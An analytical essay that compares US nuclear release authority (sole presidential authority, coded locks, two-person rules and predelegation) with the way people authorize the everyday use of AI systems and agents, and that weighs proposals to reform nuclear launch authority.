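# Who authorizes use: nuclear release authority and everyday decisions to use AI

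## What it means to authorize the use of a technology

In the United States, only the president may order the use of a nuclear weapon, and he or she needs nobody's consent to do so. This is called sole authority. No office holds equivalent authority over the use of artificial intelligence (AI). Officials, soldiers, companies and private people use AI systems every day, mostly under general permissions given before the specific task arose. Both arrangements authorize the use of a technology, but they differ in how many people decide and how much those people know about the act they are permitting.

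They also differ in scale. The United States detonated the only two nuclear weapons ever used in war, over Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, and over Nagasaki three days later. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on September 29, put weekly users of its chatbot, ChatGPT, at 1.2 billion. By December 2 the figure was "more than 1.2 billion", and over 100 million people were paying, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report on a company briefing. These figures come from OpenAI and cover only ChatGPT.

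They are also counts of people, whereas the figure for nuclear weapons is a count of acts. A closer match appears in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, where an OpenAI product lead says that users create 1.5 billion images a week with a single ChatGPT feature. That is roughly 2,500 images a second.

### What counts as a use

A nuclear detonation happens at a specific time and place, and nobody doubts afterwards that it happened. One decision to use a nuclear weapon can also cause enormous destruction. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, in an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), recalls that the firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 took more than 300 American bombers and killed more than 100,000 people. At Hiroshima, one aircraft destroyed a city with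 one weapon.

Strategists use the word "use" more loosely, though. Panda says nuclear weapons have worked best as political tools, and he cites the American strategist Bernard Brodie, who argued in 1946 that the chief purpose of armed forces would from then on be to avert wars. On that view, a country uses its arsenal every day, because even weapons in storage deter attack. This sense is too broad for a question about who may order what, since keeping a weapon as a deterrent takes no launch order. The use that only the president may order is employment, meaning setting off a weapon against a target. That excludes deterrence and tests such as the Trinity explosion of July 1945.

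AI use has no such natural unit. When OpenAI compared ChatGPT with Google's search engine, it counted every question that triggered a web search, so one conversation could contain many uses, as Free Press Journal explains. Uses are even harder to count with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps by using software tools. OpenAI's "dots", introduced in September 2026, stay on all the time and act without a prompt. They watch a connected mailbox or calendar and flag changes that the owner may have missed. Someone who leaves one running overnight is, in some sense, using AI while asleep, but it would be hard to say how many times.

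The range of tasks matters more than the counting. People ask ChatGPT for help with writing and code, look up products, and ask about their money and their health. Armed forces can use AI to help select targets. The range is wide even within nuclear forces. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, held a roundtable for more than 60 people from government, industry and research, with funding from the Future of Life Institute. Participants listed eight ways AI could be used in a nuclear arsenal's systems, including predicting when equipment will need maintenance and directing the forces themselves, which at the extreme would mean giving a machine authority to launch. They thought the risks varied greatly among these uses, and they complained that debate makes no progress when people treat "AI" as a single thing.

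Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, reaches a similar view from engineering. He argues that AI resembles nuclear technology in its tail risk, the small chance of a catastrophic and irreversible outcome, but that most uses of AI don't carry this risk. Standards, audits and liability law can govern coding assistants and automated customer service, while extreme applications call for special measures such as staged deployment, kill-switches and international coordination. The argument rests on historical analogy and doesn't measure how many uses belong in each group. It also leaves open who decides which uses are extreme, a difficult question because the same general-purpose model may be used for both customer-service replies and dangerous tasks. Still, he seems right that AI use is not one category of risk, since a rule strict enough for target selection would be unreasonable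 for writing a cover letter.

### Possession, ability, permission and execution

Saying that somebody "has" a technology may mean that they possess it, are able to use it, have permission to use it, or are the one who uses it. These can be different people.

A US nuclear bomb stored at an air base may be fitted with a permissive action link, a coded lock that keeps anyone without the code from arming the weapon. The unit that guards such a bomb possesses it but lacks the ability to set it off, because the code is kept elsewhere. Permission to use the bomb comes from the president, who has release authority, the recognized power to order a weapon's use. The president may never have been near the bomb, and an aircrew would carry out the order.

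Suppose a company subscribes to ChatGPT Enterprise and forbids its employees to give client records to any AI system. OpenAI possesses the model. The employees can use dots from the start because, as Mediasat notes, the agents are on by default in Enterprise workspaces. An employee could therefore give a dot client records but is not permitted to, and only the company's rule, and perhaps a software setting, prevents it. When the employee gives the dot a task that the rule allows, the agent carries out the steps on its own remote computer.

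The two cases differ in whether ability or permission comes first. The lock on a nuclear weapon is meant to stop anyone from using it before they have permission. With AI, people can usually use the technology before anyone has authorized it, and permission comes later as a written policy, if at all.

Possession also differs. Panda notes that only two isotopes are suitable for the core of a nuclear weapon, which gives inspectors something definite to account for, and that states have always monopolized the nuclear material in weapons programs. Private firms are central to making and distributing the computing hardware that AI depends on, and there is no agreed threshold for how much of it is dangerous. Makrehchi adds that fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas AI models spread cheaply once a developer releases their weights, the numbers set during training that make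 the model work. Anyone who downloads such an open-weight model and has the hardware to run it gains both possession and ability. A license or a law can then withhold only permission, out of the four.

### Permission for one act, and permission in advance

Permission can be specific or standing. A specific authorization permits one particular use, as when a president orders a strike. A standing permission covers many future uses that nobody has yet considered individually, as when an employer tells staff that they may use a chatbot for drafting.

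A single AI agent can operate under both standing permission and case-by-case approval. A dot has standing permission to read its owner's mail because the owner connected the account once, and it works through whatever arrives. It can also buy things through ChatGPT Wallet, a payment service that OpenAI built with American Express, Chase, Mastercard and Visa, but the user must confirm every payment. OpenAI evidently thought that spending money required a decision each time, unlike reading mail or a calendar.

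The line between a specific authorization and a standing permission is less clear than the definitions suggest. A user who confirms a payment has authorized that purchase, but probably not each website the agent visited to find it or the offers it passed over. Every specific authorization leaves some details to whoever carries it out. It differs from a standing permission because a person was shown the particular act, with its price and purpose, and could have refused. If the user clicks through a confirmation without reading it, the definition is met but its purpose, having a person consider the act, is not.

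A weakness of standing permissions is that the use can change while the permission stays the same. The Federation of American Scientists warns of "function creep" in nuclear settings, where tools adopted for support work, such as logistics or sorting images, could come to be used for higher-risk decisions. It suggests explicit firebreaks that would keep a tool from taking on a more sensitive function without new review, new testing and fresh policy authorization. The same problem can arise outside nuclear settings. An office that approved a chatbot for summarizing applications may find a year later that staff are using it, without approval, to rank the applicants.

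Panda suggests that AI may never have what he calls its "Hiroshima moment", which would make this more likely. AI may instead spread as electricity and aviation did, through steady improvement and piecemeal adoption. There would then be no obvious occasion to ask who had agreed to it.

Permission is always a form of control before use, as are locks, tests that a system must pass before deployment, and two-person rules, which require two authorized people to carry out a critical step together. Review after use, such as an audit, an inquiry or a lawsuit, examines what somebody has already done. Nuclear safety depends almost entirely on control before use, since no later finding can reverse a detonation. Mistakes in most uses of AI are easier to correct. The sender of a bad letter can send a better one, and a bank can often refund a mistaken payment. Review after use is therefore a sensible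 main safeguard for much of what people do with AI, but a poor one for choosing targets. It also matters more where standing permissions are the norm, because it may be the first time anyone examines a particular act, though often no review takes place.

### Civilian control and accountability

Civilian control means that armed force is subordinate to elected or otherwise lawful civilian political authority. The president's sole authority over nuclear weapons is a strong form of it, since no general may order a strike on his own. A technology company is civilian in the sense that it is not an army, and it may refuse to let an army use its product for a particular purpose. That refusal restrains armed force, but it is not civilian control, because no voter or legislature gave the company that role.

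The distinction mattered less for the bomb than it does for AI. The US government led the research on nuclear weapons and oversaw their safeguards, whereas private firms lead American AI research. The Federation of American Scientists roundtable concluded that this limits how far the government can directly steer that research. Most AI use involves no armed force, so civilian control is not an issue for a hospital or a bank.

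*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a widely cited paper by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify some conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may then face consequences. The possibility of consequences distinguishes being held to account from merely supplying information. A company that publishes a report on how people misuse its chatbot has supplied information, but it doesn't meet Bovens's conditions unless some body can question it about the report and impose some consequence for a bad answer.

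The employee with the dot fits easily into the scheme as the actor, with a manager as the forum. If the matter is serious, a regulator or a court can also be a forum. The agent may leave a record of its steps, which can help the employee explain what happened, but the agent can't be fired or fined.

A president who ordered a nuclear strike would be accountable to several forums, including Congress, which can impeach, and the voters, none of which has to agree beforehand. Sole authority therefore lets one person authorize a strike while leaving accountability formally in place, though the forums might be unable to meet after a nuclear war. Civilian control and accountability can also exist without each other. An elected leader may lawfully command the armed forces without explaining anything to anyone, and a software firm may answer to courts, regulators and shareholders without being part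 of civilian control.

### What the nuclear comparison is good for

AI and nuclear weapons differ enough that it is fair to ask whether comparing them is useful. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history, strategy or institutions for lessons about governing AI. She reports critics' objection that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is general-purpose and has applications across the economy. Critics add that AI is digital and hard to detect, that companies rather than states do much of the development, and that people disagree about how dangerous it is.

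Hatz accepts these differences but still considers the comparison useful. She finds that much of what writers take from nuclear history does not depend on AI closely resembling nuclear technology. They borrow concepts such as deterrence to describe rivalry over AI. They cite the sweeping plans of the 1940s for international control of atomic energy, though they failed, as evidence that governments can at least discuss radical proposals. They also learn from the places where the analogy fails. Her best example is the idea of an AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors account for nuclear material. Scholars who examined the idea repeatedly found that software is far harder to monitor than uranium, which led several to turn to controlling the advanced chips on which AI runs.

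Her conclusion deserves somewhat less weight because of how she selected the works. Hatz included only those that drew explicitly on the nuclear domain for insights about AI, and left out those that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory. Such a sample will tend to favor the comparison, since it consists of work by people who found it worth pursuing. Still, the claim that a difference can be instructive does not depend on the sample, and the chip example supports it.

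Authority over use is also missing from the four problem areas into which Hatz sorts the literature: the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The closest she comes is a passing reference to "Permissive Action Links for AI", a technical proposal, in connection with a 2024 study by Jeffrey Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing the more complex safety technologies took close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. He studied whether rival states would share such a lock and did not address who should hold the code.

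## How a US nuclear strike is authorized and carried out

The plastic card kept near the US president only proves the holder's identity and has no code that arms a nuclear weapon. A command center at the Pentagon sends out the codes that unlock the missiles. Many people confuse the card with these codes, as Knight-Boyle explains in *All the King's Weapons*, a 2025 study for the Federation of American Scientists. The procedures around the president are meant to confirm that an order is genuine and then carry it out quickly, and they do much less to establish whether the order is a good one.

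### How the decision came to belong to one person

President Harry Truman never formally ordered the bombing of Hiroshima. Secretary of War Henry Stimson approved the strike directive on July 25, 1945, and Truman gave no written approval, according to *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, a historical primer from The President and the Bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, later described Truman's role as "noninterference". The directive told the air force to drop the first bomb on one of four listed cities as soon as the weather allowed after about August 3, and to drop more as they became ready, in effect a standing permission with no limit on the number of bombs.

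Truman withdrew that permission on August 10, the day after Nagasaki. Groves had told the Army chief of staff, George Marshall, that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. Marshall wrote back by hand that it was "not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President". Presidential control therefore began as a way to restrain use. Truman told his cabinet that day that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. Japan had just offered to surrender, which Knight-Boyle thinks probably influenced him too.

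The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 indirectly strengthened the president's control over nuclear weapons. The act gave custody of the weapons to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and let the president direct the commission to hand them over to the armed forces. It did not say who could order their use, but the military could not use weapons it did not have. Truman resisted repeated requests to give the military custody. In July 1948 he said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop a bomb, and he never let the armed forces hold more than nine complete weapons.

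There was still no formal rule in May 1948, when the secretary of the Army, Kenneth Royall, pointed out that the power to authorize use might lie with the president, some other official, or the Joint Chiefs of Staff acting on their own initiative. The National Security Council, the president's committee of senior security officials, answered in September with a paper called NSC-30, which left the decision to the "Chief Executive when he considers such decision to be required".

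Sole authority rests on policy and on a reading of the Constitution, with some support from statutes. In November 1950 the White House claimed that "by law" only the president could authorize use of the bomb. *The President and the Bomb* calls this incorrect, because no statute directly regulated the matter and Truman's government had settled it by directive. The usual argument today is constitutional. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) says that the authority is inherent in the president's role as commander in chief. That argument became common only later, which doesn't make it wrong but does suggest that the present procedure may not be the only lawful way to exercise the commander-in-chief power.

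The reason for giving the president sole authority has also changed. Truman wanted to stop generals from using the bomb too readily. Once the Soviet Union could attack with little warning, officials defended sole authority because one person can respond faster than a group. For a time, presidents even authorized some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, a practice called predelegation. Much of today's argument is about whether sole authority can serve two nearly opposite purposes, restraining nuclear use and allowing a fast response.

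### From warning to launch

Most of the planning for a strike happens long before anyone orders one. The president issues guidance on what nuclear weapons should achieve if deterrence fails. The secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs turn it into more detailed instructions, and military planners match weapons to targets. Lawyers check the plans against the law of armed conflict. The ready-made options go into a "black book" that stays near the president. The set is apparently growing. *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026) quotes Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, as saying that the department is increasing the options available.

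The political scientist Peter Feaver distinguishes cases where the military wakes up the president from cases where the president wakes up the military. The system's designers had in mind the military waking the president. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and ground radars later track the missile. Officers at US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces, and at the North American warning center judge how likely the attack is to be real. They bring in more senior people step by step, and then the president. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably go to the president at once.

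The STRATCOM commander then explains the options on a conference call, where the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff can give advice but have no vote. The chairman is part of the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command, as General Mark Milley told Congress in 2021 when he held the post. Some advisers might be out of reach in an emergency, and the president is free to ignore the others.

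If the president wants to discuss nuclear options, the Pentagon's command center convenes a formal decision conference. A military aide is always close by with the "football", a briefcase weighing about 40 pounds that holds the black book and communications equipment. After Jimmy Carter complained that the plans were too complicated, officials cut them down to a list that one former aide compared to a "Denny's breakfast menu". The president can also do nothing until an incoming attack lands, or ask for an option that isn't on the list. Planners could design a small new strike fairly quickly, including a shortened legal review, but they would not have time in a crisis to design one involving hundreds of weapons.

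The president then reads out the code on the identity card, known as the "biscuit". After confirming that the caller is the president, the command center turns the order into an encrypted message, reportedly about 150 characters long. The message contains the chosen plan, the launch time, authentication codes, and the codes that unlock the weapons. The secretary of defense may help confirm that the order came from the president, but an officer at the command center can do this instead, so this role gives the secretary no veto. If an attack destroys the command center, aircraft can take over. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says that by some estimates the whole network contains 250 separate systems.

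Crews open safes and compare the message with their own sealed cards. On a submarine, the captain and the executive officer take out a key that the crew needs for firing. On land, five two-officer crews together control a squadron of 50 missiles, and each crew votes to launch by turning its keys at the set time. Two votes are enough, so a single crew can't start a launch, but the missiles would still fly if three of the five crews refused. Nobody can recall or disarm the missiles after launch.

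| Event | Published time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect a launch | Almost immediately | Description of the system by Knight-Boyle |
| Radars pick up the missiles | About 10 minutes after launch | Estimate; depends on the launch point |
| Missiles from Russia reach the United States | About 30 minutes, or half that from a nearby submarine | Approximate flight times given by the Congressional Research Service |
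| The president decides | Less than 10 minutes | Analysts' estimate |
| Command center sends the order | About a minute | Estimate by Bruce Blair, an outside expert |
| Land-based missiles fire | About 2 minutes after the order | Blair's estimate |
| Submarine missiles fire | About 15 minutes after the order | Blair's estimate |

These numbers describe the worst case, in which the president tries to launch before enemy warheads arrive. But Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, points out in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that submarines at sea would probably survive an attack, and that current policy allows the president to "ride out" a strike and respond afterwards.

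When the president starts the process, no such deadline applies. The order would take much the same route, but the officers who received it would have time to ask what was happening. Robert Kehler, a former head of STRATCOM, told Knight-Boyle that he would first have asked whether the circumstances were extreme and vital national interests were at stake. Feaver has told the Senate that a president would need many people to cooperate, and that their questions would slow the process. But no rule requires the president to wait for their agreement.

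### What the locks and paired crews prevent

Under the two-person rule, no missile officer can launch alone. Two must turn their keys together, and a submarine launch reportedly needs four people. The rule makes a rogue act or a single person's mistake much less likely. It fails if the people involved conspire, and it doesn't require any of them to judge the president's reasons.

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that serves as a physical barrier. The first nuclear weapons had no such lock, which is why Truman cared so much about who held them. Custody stopped working as a safeguard during the 1950s, when the military wanted weapons ready for immediate use and new "sealed-pit" designs kept the nuclear core permanently inside the weapon. By January 1961, the armed forces held about 90 percent of a stockpile of more than 18,000 weapons, according to The President and the Bomb.

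Many of those weapons were in Europe, some of them close to allied aircraft and crews. Officials worried that an ally or a rogue unit could seize one and use it without the president's approval. In June 1962, President John F. Kennedy decided in National Security Action Memorandum 160 to fit locks to the US weapons assigned to NATO commands. The locks allowed weapons to stay near the front line without giving the people there the ability to use them.

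Submarines relied for much longer on their crews and the keys and safes aboard. A crew cut off from its commanders could still physically launch until the Navy installed a coded control device on its Trident missiles. Knight-Boyle says the Navy finished this work in 1997, but she cites a Pentagon report from February 1995, which could only have given that date as a plan.

The table below compares the safeguards by what each is built to do.

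| Safeguard | Theft of a weapon | A rogue officer | A forged order | An unwise but valid presidential order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL or similar coded lock | Strong: the thief lacks the code | Strong, unless the officer has the code | Useful: the forger must also supply the code | None: the code comes with the order |
| Two-person rule | Some: nobody is alone with the weapon | Strong against one person, weak against a conspiracy | Some: a second person checks the message | None |
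| Authentication codes | None | Useful: an officer can't easily pose as the president | Strong | None: they confirm only who gave the order |
| Voting by missile crews | None | Strong against a single crew | Little: every crew sees the same message | Very weak: two crews out of five are enough |
| Advice and legal review | None | Little | Some: a conference could expose the forgery | Weak: the president can disregard advice |
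| Duty to refuse illegal orders | None | Some: colleagues may refuse to help | Little: a good forgery looks lawful | Weak: an unwise order may be legal |

The first three columns each contain at least one strong safeguard. The last has none, because a lock that could stop an unwise presidential order would require giving someone else the power to decide what is unwise, and US policy gives nobody that power. The remaining protection depends mainly on whether the officers who receive the order would refuse it.

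### Whether officers could refuse

Military law requires service members to obey lawful orders and disobey unlawful ones. A nuclear strike must meet the same legal tests as any other attack. It has to be necessary for a military purpose, distinguish between military targets and civilians, and avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. An order that clearly failed these tests would be illegal even if it came from the president.

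Very few people would know enough to refuse on those grounds. A missile crew underground sees a valid code and knows almost nothing about why the president sent the order. Feaver testified that officers presume an order is legal when it comes through the proper chain of command. In practice, the judgment falls to the senior officers at the command center and to the STRATCOM commander. Kehler says he can't imagine them complying with an illegal order, though he concedes it is possible. The Congressional Research Service expects that legal doubts would more often lead to consultation and a changed order than to refusal.

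An officer has good reasons to hesitate before refusing an order. Lawyers have already reviewed the options in the black book, so the officer would have to object that using this plan, on this day, is unlawful. Refusing a lawful order in wartime can carry the death penalty. The legal tests also leave a lot of room for judgment. Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, considers a strike that kills 7 million Russian civilians but saves 170 million Americans to be proportionate if someone can show that it would have that effect. The officers weighing such a claim would have legal advice but would not usually be lawyers, and no court would rule on it beforehand.

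Officials have sometimes tried to add themselves as a check on launch orders. In 1974 Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger, alarmed by President Richard Nixon's behavior, told military officials to check with him or the secretary of state before acting on a launch order from the president. In the last days of Donald Trump's first term, Milley told officers to call him if such an order came. Neither man had the authority to block an order, and officers below them would not have had to follow their instructions. In April 2026 a story spread about a confrontation over Trump's use of the nuclear codes. International Business Times UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* reports that nobody had independently verified the story and that the White House called it false, so it should not be counted as a case of refusal.

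A president may also be able to replace an officer who refuses. For this reason, the Los Angeles Times' *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (2026), an opinion article by an outside contributor, questions whether refusal is a real check. This doubt seems strongest when there is no hurry, because the president then has time to find someone else. Refusal is probably most useful against an order with no apparent provocation. In a war, an order is more plausible and its legality is easier to defend, so refusal offers much less protection. Weaver himself says there isn't much protection against a president who becomes erratic in a war.

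### The case against a single decider

Critics of sole authority point out that presidents are fallible. Richard Nixon drank heavily before he resigned. Bill Clinton reportedly mislaid his identity codes for months, and after Ronald Reagan was shot in 1981, the FBI recovered his code card from a hospital trash can. Losing the card could leave a president unable to prove his identity, though it wouldn't let a stranger start a war. Bad judgment is more dangerous, because the rest of the system will carry out a president's bad order.

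The concern became more pressing during the US war with Iran in 2026. On April 7 Trump wrote that "a whole civilization will die tonight". The Los Angeles Times contributor notes that even the attack on Iran, which he considers badly conceived, needed planning by many civilian and military officials, whereas a nuclear order could take minutes. *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (Slovic and McDermott, 2026) argues that Trump shows many of the psychological characteristics that could lead to unwise nuclear use. Trump said on October 15 that he would not use nuclear weapons against Iran, but at the end of that month more than 200 civil society groups still asked Congress to make clear that it did not authorize such use (Common Dreams, *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran*). A reader who trusts Trump may reject these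 arguments, which are mostly about him, but the objection to the system is that it must work under whoever wins the next election.

Critics also point out that US warning systems wrongly reported nuclear attacks several times during the Cold War, and that a president who had responded at once would have started a nuclear war. They object, too, that it is undemocratic for one person to be able to make so large a decision. In a poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and Carnegie Corporation of New York, 61 percent of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with the arrangement.

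The best-known reform would require the consent of Congress for first use. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced their Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act in January 2025. The bill, as quoted in Sirota's *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World*, bars federal spending on a first-use strike unless Congress has declared war and expressly authorized the strike. Congress has not declared war since the Second World War, so in practice the bill would nearly ban first use. It had 26 cosponsors in the House and 7 in the Senate and had received no hearing by early 2026, according to *How to Get Mad King Trump's Tiny Fingers Off the Nuclear Button*, a Common Dreams opinion piece supporting the bill.

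The bill counts a strike as first use unless the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have already confirmed that a nuclear strike on the United States or its allies has taken place. Read literally, this definition might also forbid a launch while enemy missiles are still in the air. That goes beyond what most people mean by first use, though the bill's supporters may welcome it.

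A second group of proposals would involve other officials. Representative Scott Peters's bill of May 2025 would require the secretary of defense to certify to Congress that a first-strike order is valid and legal. The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would have the secretary certify that the order is valid and the attorney general certify that it is legal, except under enemy attack. The Los Angeles Times contributor would accept a weaker requirement to consult congressional leaders before first use, except in a declared war or a truly imminent nuclear attack.

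Defenders of sole authority reply first that speed matters. If the second official is dead, unreachable or disagrees, the country might be unable to respond to an attack. This argument is strong for retaliation but much weaker against proposals limited to first use, because a president who starts a nuclear exchange usually chooses the moment. Even Knight-Boyle, who finds serious faults in every proposal, accepts that there is no time pressure when the president initiates the order. But she replies that the line between first use and retaliation is unclear, and officials might argue about whether an attack was imminent while one was on its way.

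Another reply is that a nuclear threat may be less convincing if it depends on a vote in Congress. Allies without nuclear weapons rely on an American threat to use them, possibly first, if an enemy inflicts extreme damage, and Dumbacher notes that these allies want continued commitments. It is hard to say how much deterrence would be lost, since nobody can observe the attacks that a threat prevented. Anyone who thinks that first-use threats protect allies will see a real loss, though it will seem small to those who think no president would carry them out.

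According to the argument from unity of command, the armed forces need one clear source of orders, and it should be someone the voters chose. Giving the secretary of defense a veto would place an unelected check on an elected president, and the secretary, as the president's appointee, might also be too loyal to use it. Neither objection applies to Congress, whose members are elected and don't owe their jobs to the president. But Congress is slow, and its claim to control how the commander in chief fights is weaker in the middle of a war.

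Other arrangements show that unity of command doesn't have to mean one person. In the Soviet Union, a committee, the Politburo, delegated to the military the power to use nuclear weapons. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain each needed the other's consent to use the bomb against a third country. The only nuclear attacks in history took place under that rule, so shared consent is compatible with using the weapon. But the United States had weeks to plan each strike and faced no enemy able to retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the example is weak evidence about decisions made with a 30-minute warning. Truman later refused to promise Britain anything so binding.

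It is uncertain whether Congress could impose such a rule today. The Congressional Research Service treated this as an unresolved constitutional question in 2017, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons, & More from CRS*. Presidents would probably resist. The White House's *Statement by the President* (2025), which Trump issued on signing a defense bill, accepts duties to notify Congress before certain military actions only where advance notice is feasible and consistent with his constitutional powers. The statement does not concern nuclear launches, but the same reasoning would cover them. In 2026 Congress passed a resolution ordering an end to hostilities against Iran, but it did not stop the military action.

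Sirota's better argument for legislation is that it might change what officers do. At present, an officer who doubts an order has to decide whether millions of deaths are proportionate. Under the Markey and Lieu bill, the officer could ask a factual question instead: whether Congress had declared war and authorized the strike. A president could still insist that the law was unconstitutional, and the officer would have no time to find out. But refusing an order that contradicts a statute is easier to justify than refusing one that seems disproportionate. Knight-Boyle concludes that sole authority may be the best system available as long as nuclear weapons exist, and she means this as a criticism of the weapons. She is probably right about retaliation under attack, but the case is much less settled for a first strike in peacetime, because the main reason for haste is missing.

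### Keeping the decision human

Beyond these proposals about which people should decide, a newer set of commitments concerns whether a person decides at all. Section 1638 of the US defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which became law in December 2024, states that the use of AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. According to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, these safeguards include "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons. A positive action is something a person has to do, such as turning a key, so failing to stop a machine would not count.

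The provision on AI and nuclear weapons in the FY2025 NDAA is a statement of policy with no penalty attached. It protects human action in carrying out the president's decision, but it assumes that the president makes that decision and doesn't say how. A president could adopt a computer's recommendation unread without violating the provision's wording, as long as people carried out the order. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a press release from the advocacy group Encode, therefore overstates the provision when it says that the measure keeps final authorization firmly under human control.

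In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Dumbacher, who worked on the commitment while in government, says it echoes a safeguard in US policy that ensures only humans can make the decision. The agreement was a political statement with no means of inspection, but it is still useful for two rivals to have taken this position publicly.

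Both commitments allow AI in the systems that inform the president. Section 1638 says that AI could strengthen early warning networks. Dumbacher thinks the main danger is AI feeding inaccurate information into intelligence or command systems, and she notes that good data for training a model to recognize an attack is hard to find. If such a model gave a false warning of incoming missiles, a president with less than ten minutes to decide could give a valid order to retaliate, and crews could turn their keys, without anyone breaking either commitment.

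## Authority delegated in advance: nuclear weapons and cyber operations

From the late 1950s, a few American generals and admirals had secret standing permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack came and they could not reach the president. This predelegation made US nuclear authority less centralized than it appeared to the public.

In September 1994, Russian President Boris Yeltsin proposed that Russia and the United States get rid of their nuclear briefcases. Bill Clinton resisted because he valued the American briefcase, known as the football, as a sign that "only a civilian, elected leader" could decide on nuclear war, according to meeting records published by the National Security Archive (2018), a research group at George Washington University. But on January 19, 1961, the day before John F. Kennedy took office, President Dwight Eisenhower and his aide Andrew Goodpaster briefed him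 on the football's contents, and Goodpaster also showed him a book of "existing advance authorizations for the use of atomic weapons".

### Eisenhower's instructions

If only the president can order a nuclear strike, an enemy might prevent retaliation by killing the president or cutting his communications. For this reason, General Curtis LeMay, who ran the bomber force, Strategic Air Command, argued as early as 1950 that senior officers had to be able to act if a surprise attack destroyed Washington. Feaver and Geers recount his argument in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a 2017 study of predelegation.

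*First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (National Security Archive, 1998) describes how Eisenhower moved in steps toward delegating authority to use nuclear weapons in advance. In March 1956 he asked the State and Defense Departments for a policy on advance authorization. Late that year he allowed air defense forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. On May 22, 1957, he approved a broader authorization, but commanders couldn't act on it until they had detailed instructions, which took more than two years to write.

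Eisenhower's worries about the wording caused much of the delay. A draft from February 1957, reproduced in The President and the Bomb, would have limited commanders to the size and number of weapons they needed against military targets, and required them to report any use to the president immediately. At a meeting in June 1958, Eisenhower said that giving the authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". According to the National Security Archive, he did not want it passed down to officers such as the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe without his specific approval. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, feared that allied governments would learn of the instructions and try to restrict or expel US forces. In response, Eisenhower let only six or seven top commanders read them, and made each certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

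Eisenhower approved the instructions in late 1959. The historian William Burr describes them in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (2001). The recipients included the heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command. They could use nuclear weapons only if there was no time or no way to get a decision from the president or a successor, and only in response to a major attack, such as a nuclear attack on the United States or a large assault on major US forces abroad. The authority lapsed as soon as they could reach the president again.

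The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, the partly censored orders to one of these commanders, includes other safeguards. Before retaliating for a nuclear attack on the United States, the commander had to confirm by a set procedure that the attack had happened. He also had to warn bomber crews that they might be recalled on the way to their targets.

Burr points out that, despite these precautions, the instructions did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on US forces overseas. If Soviet-led armies had overrun US troops in West Germany with conventional weapons alone, the European commander could have started a nuclear war on his own authority. Eisenhower had reservations about this but accepted it, because he thought the Soviet leaders would not choose to destroy themselves.

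The military may not have kept to the limit on who held the authority, either. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command in the Pacific as an analyst at the RAND Corporation, later wrote that the Pacific commander, Admiral Harry Felt, had delegated his authority to subordinate commanders. Radio contact between Hawaii and Washington failed for part of nearly every day, and contact between Hawaii and the ships and bases farther west was also unreliable. If Ellsberg was right, the condition that the president be out of reach was met on many ordinary days, although the instructions also required an attack.

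### Kennedy, Johnson and "Furtherance"

Kennedy kept Eisenhower's instructions, although his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him in January 1961 that a subordinate who faced a large Russian military action and could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. The instructions stayed in force through the Berlin crisis and the Cuban Missile Crisis. In 1962 Kennedy tightened control in another way, by deciding to put coded locks on weapons in Europe. He was limiting what people near the weapons could do while leaving their most senior commanders free to act in an emergency.

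Kennedy's secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, also had doubts about delegating this authority. In January 1963 he told other officials that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and that only the president should decide how to respond. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that President Lyndon Johnson approve an updated version of Eisenhower's instructions. Johnson approved it on March 26, understanding it to be "basically the same" as the original.

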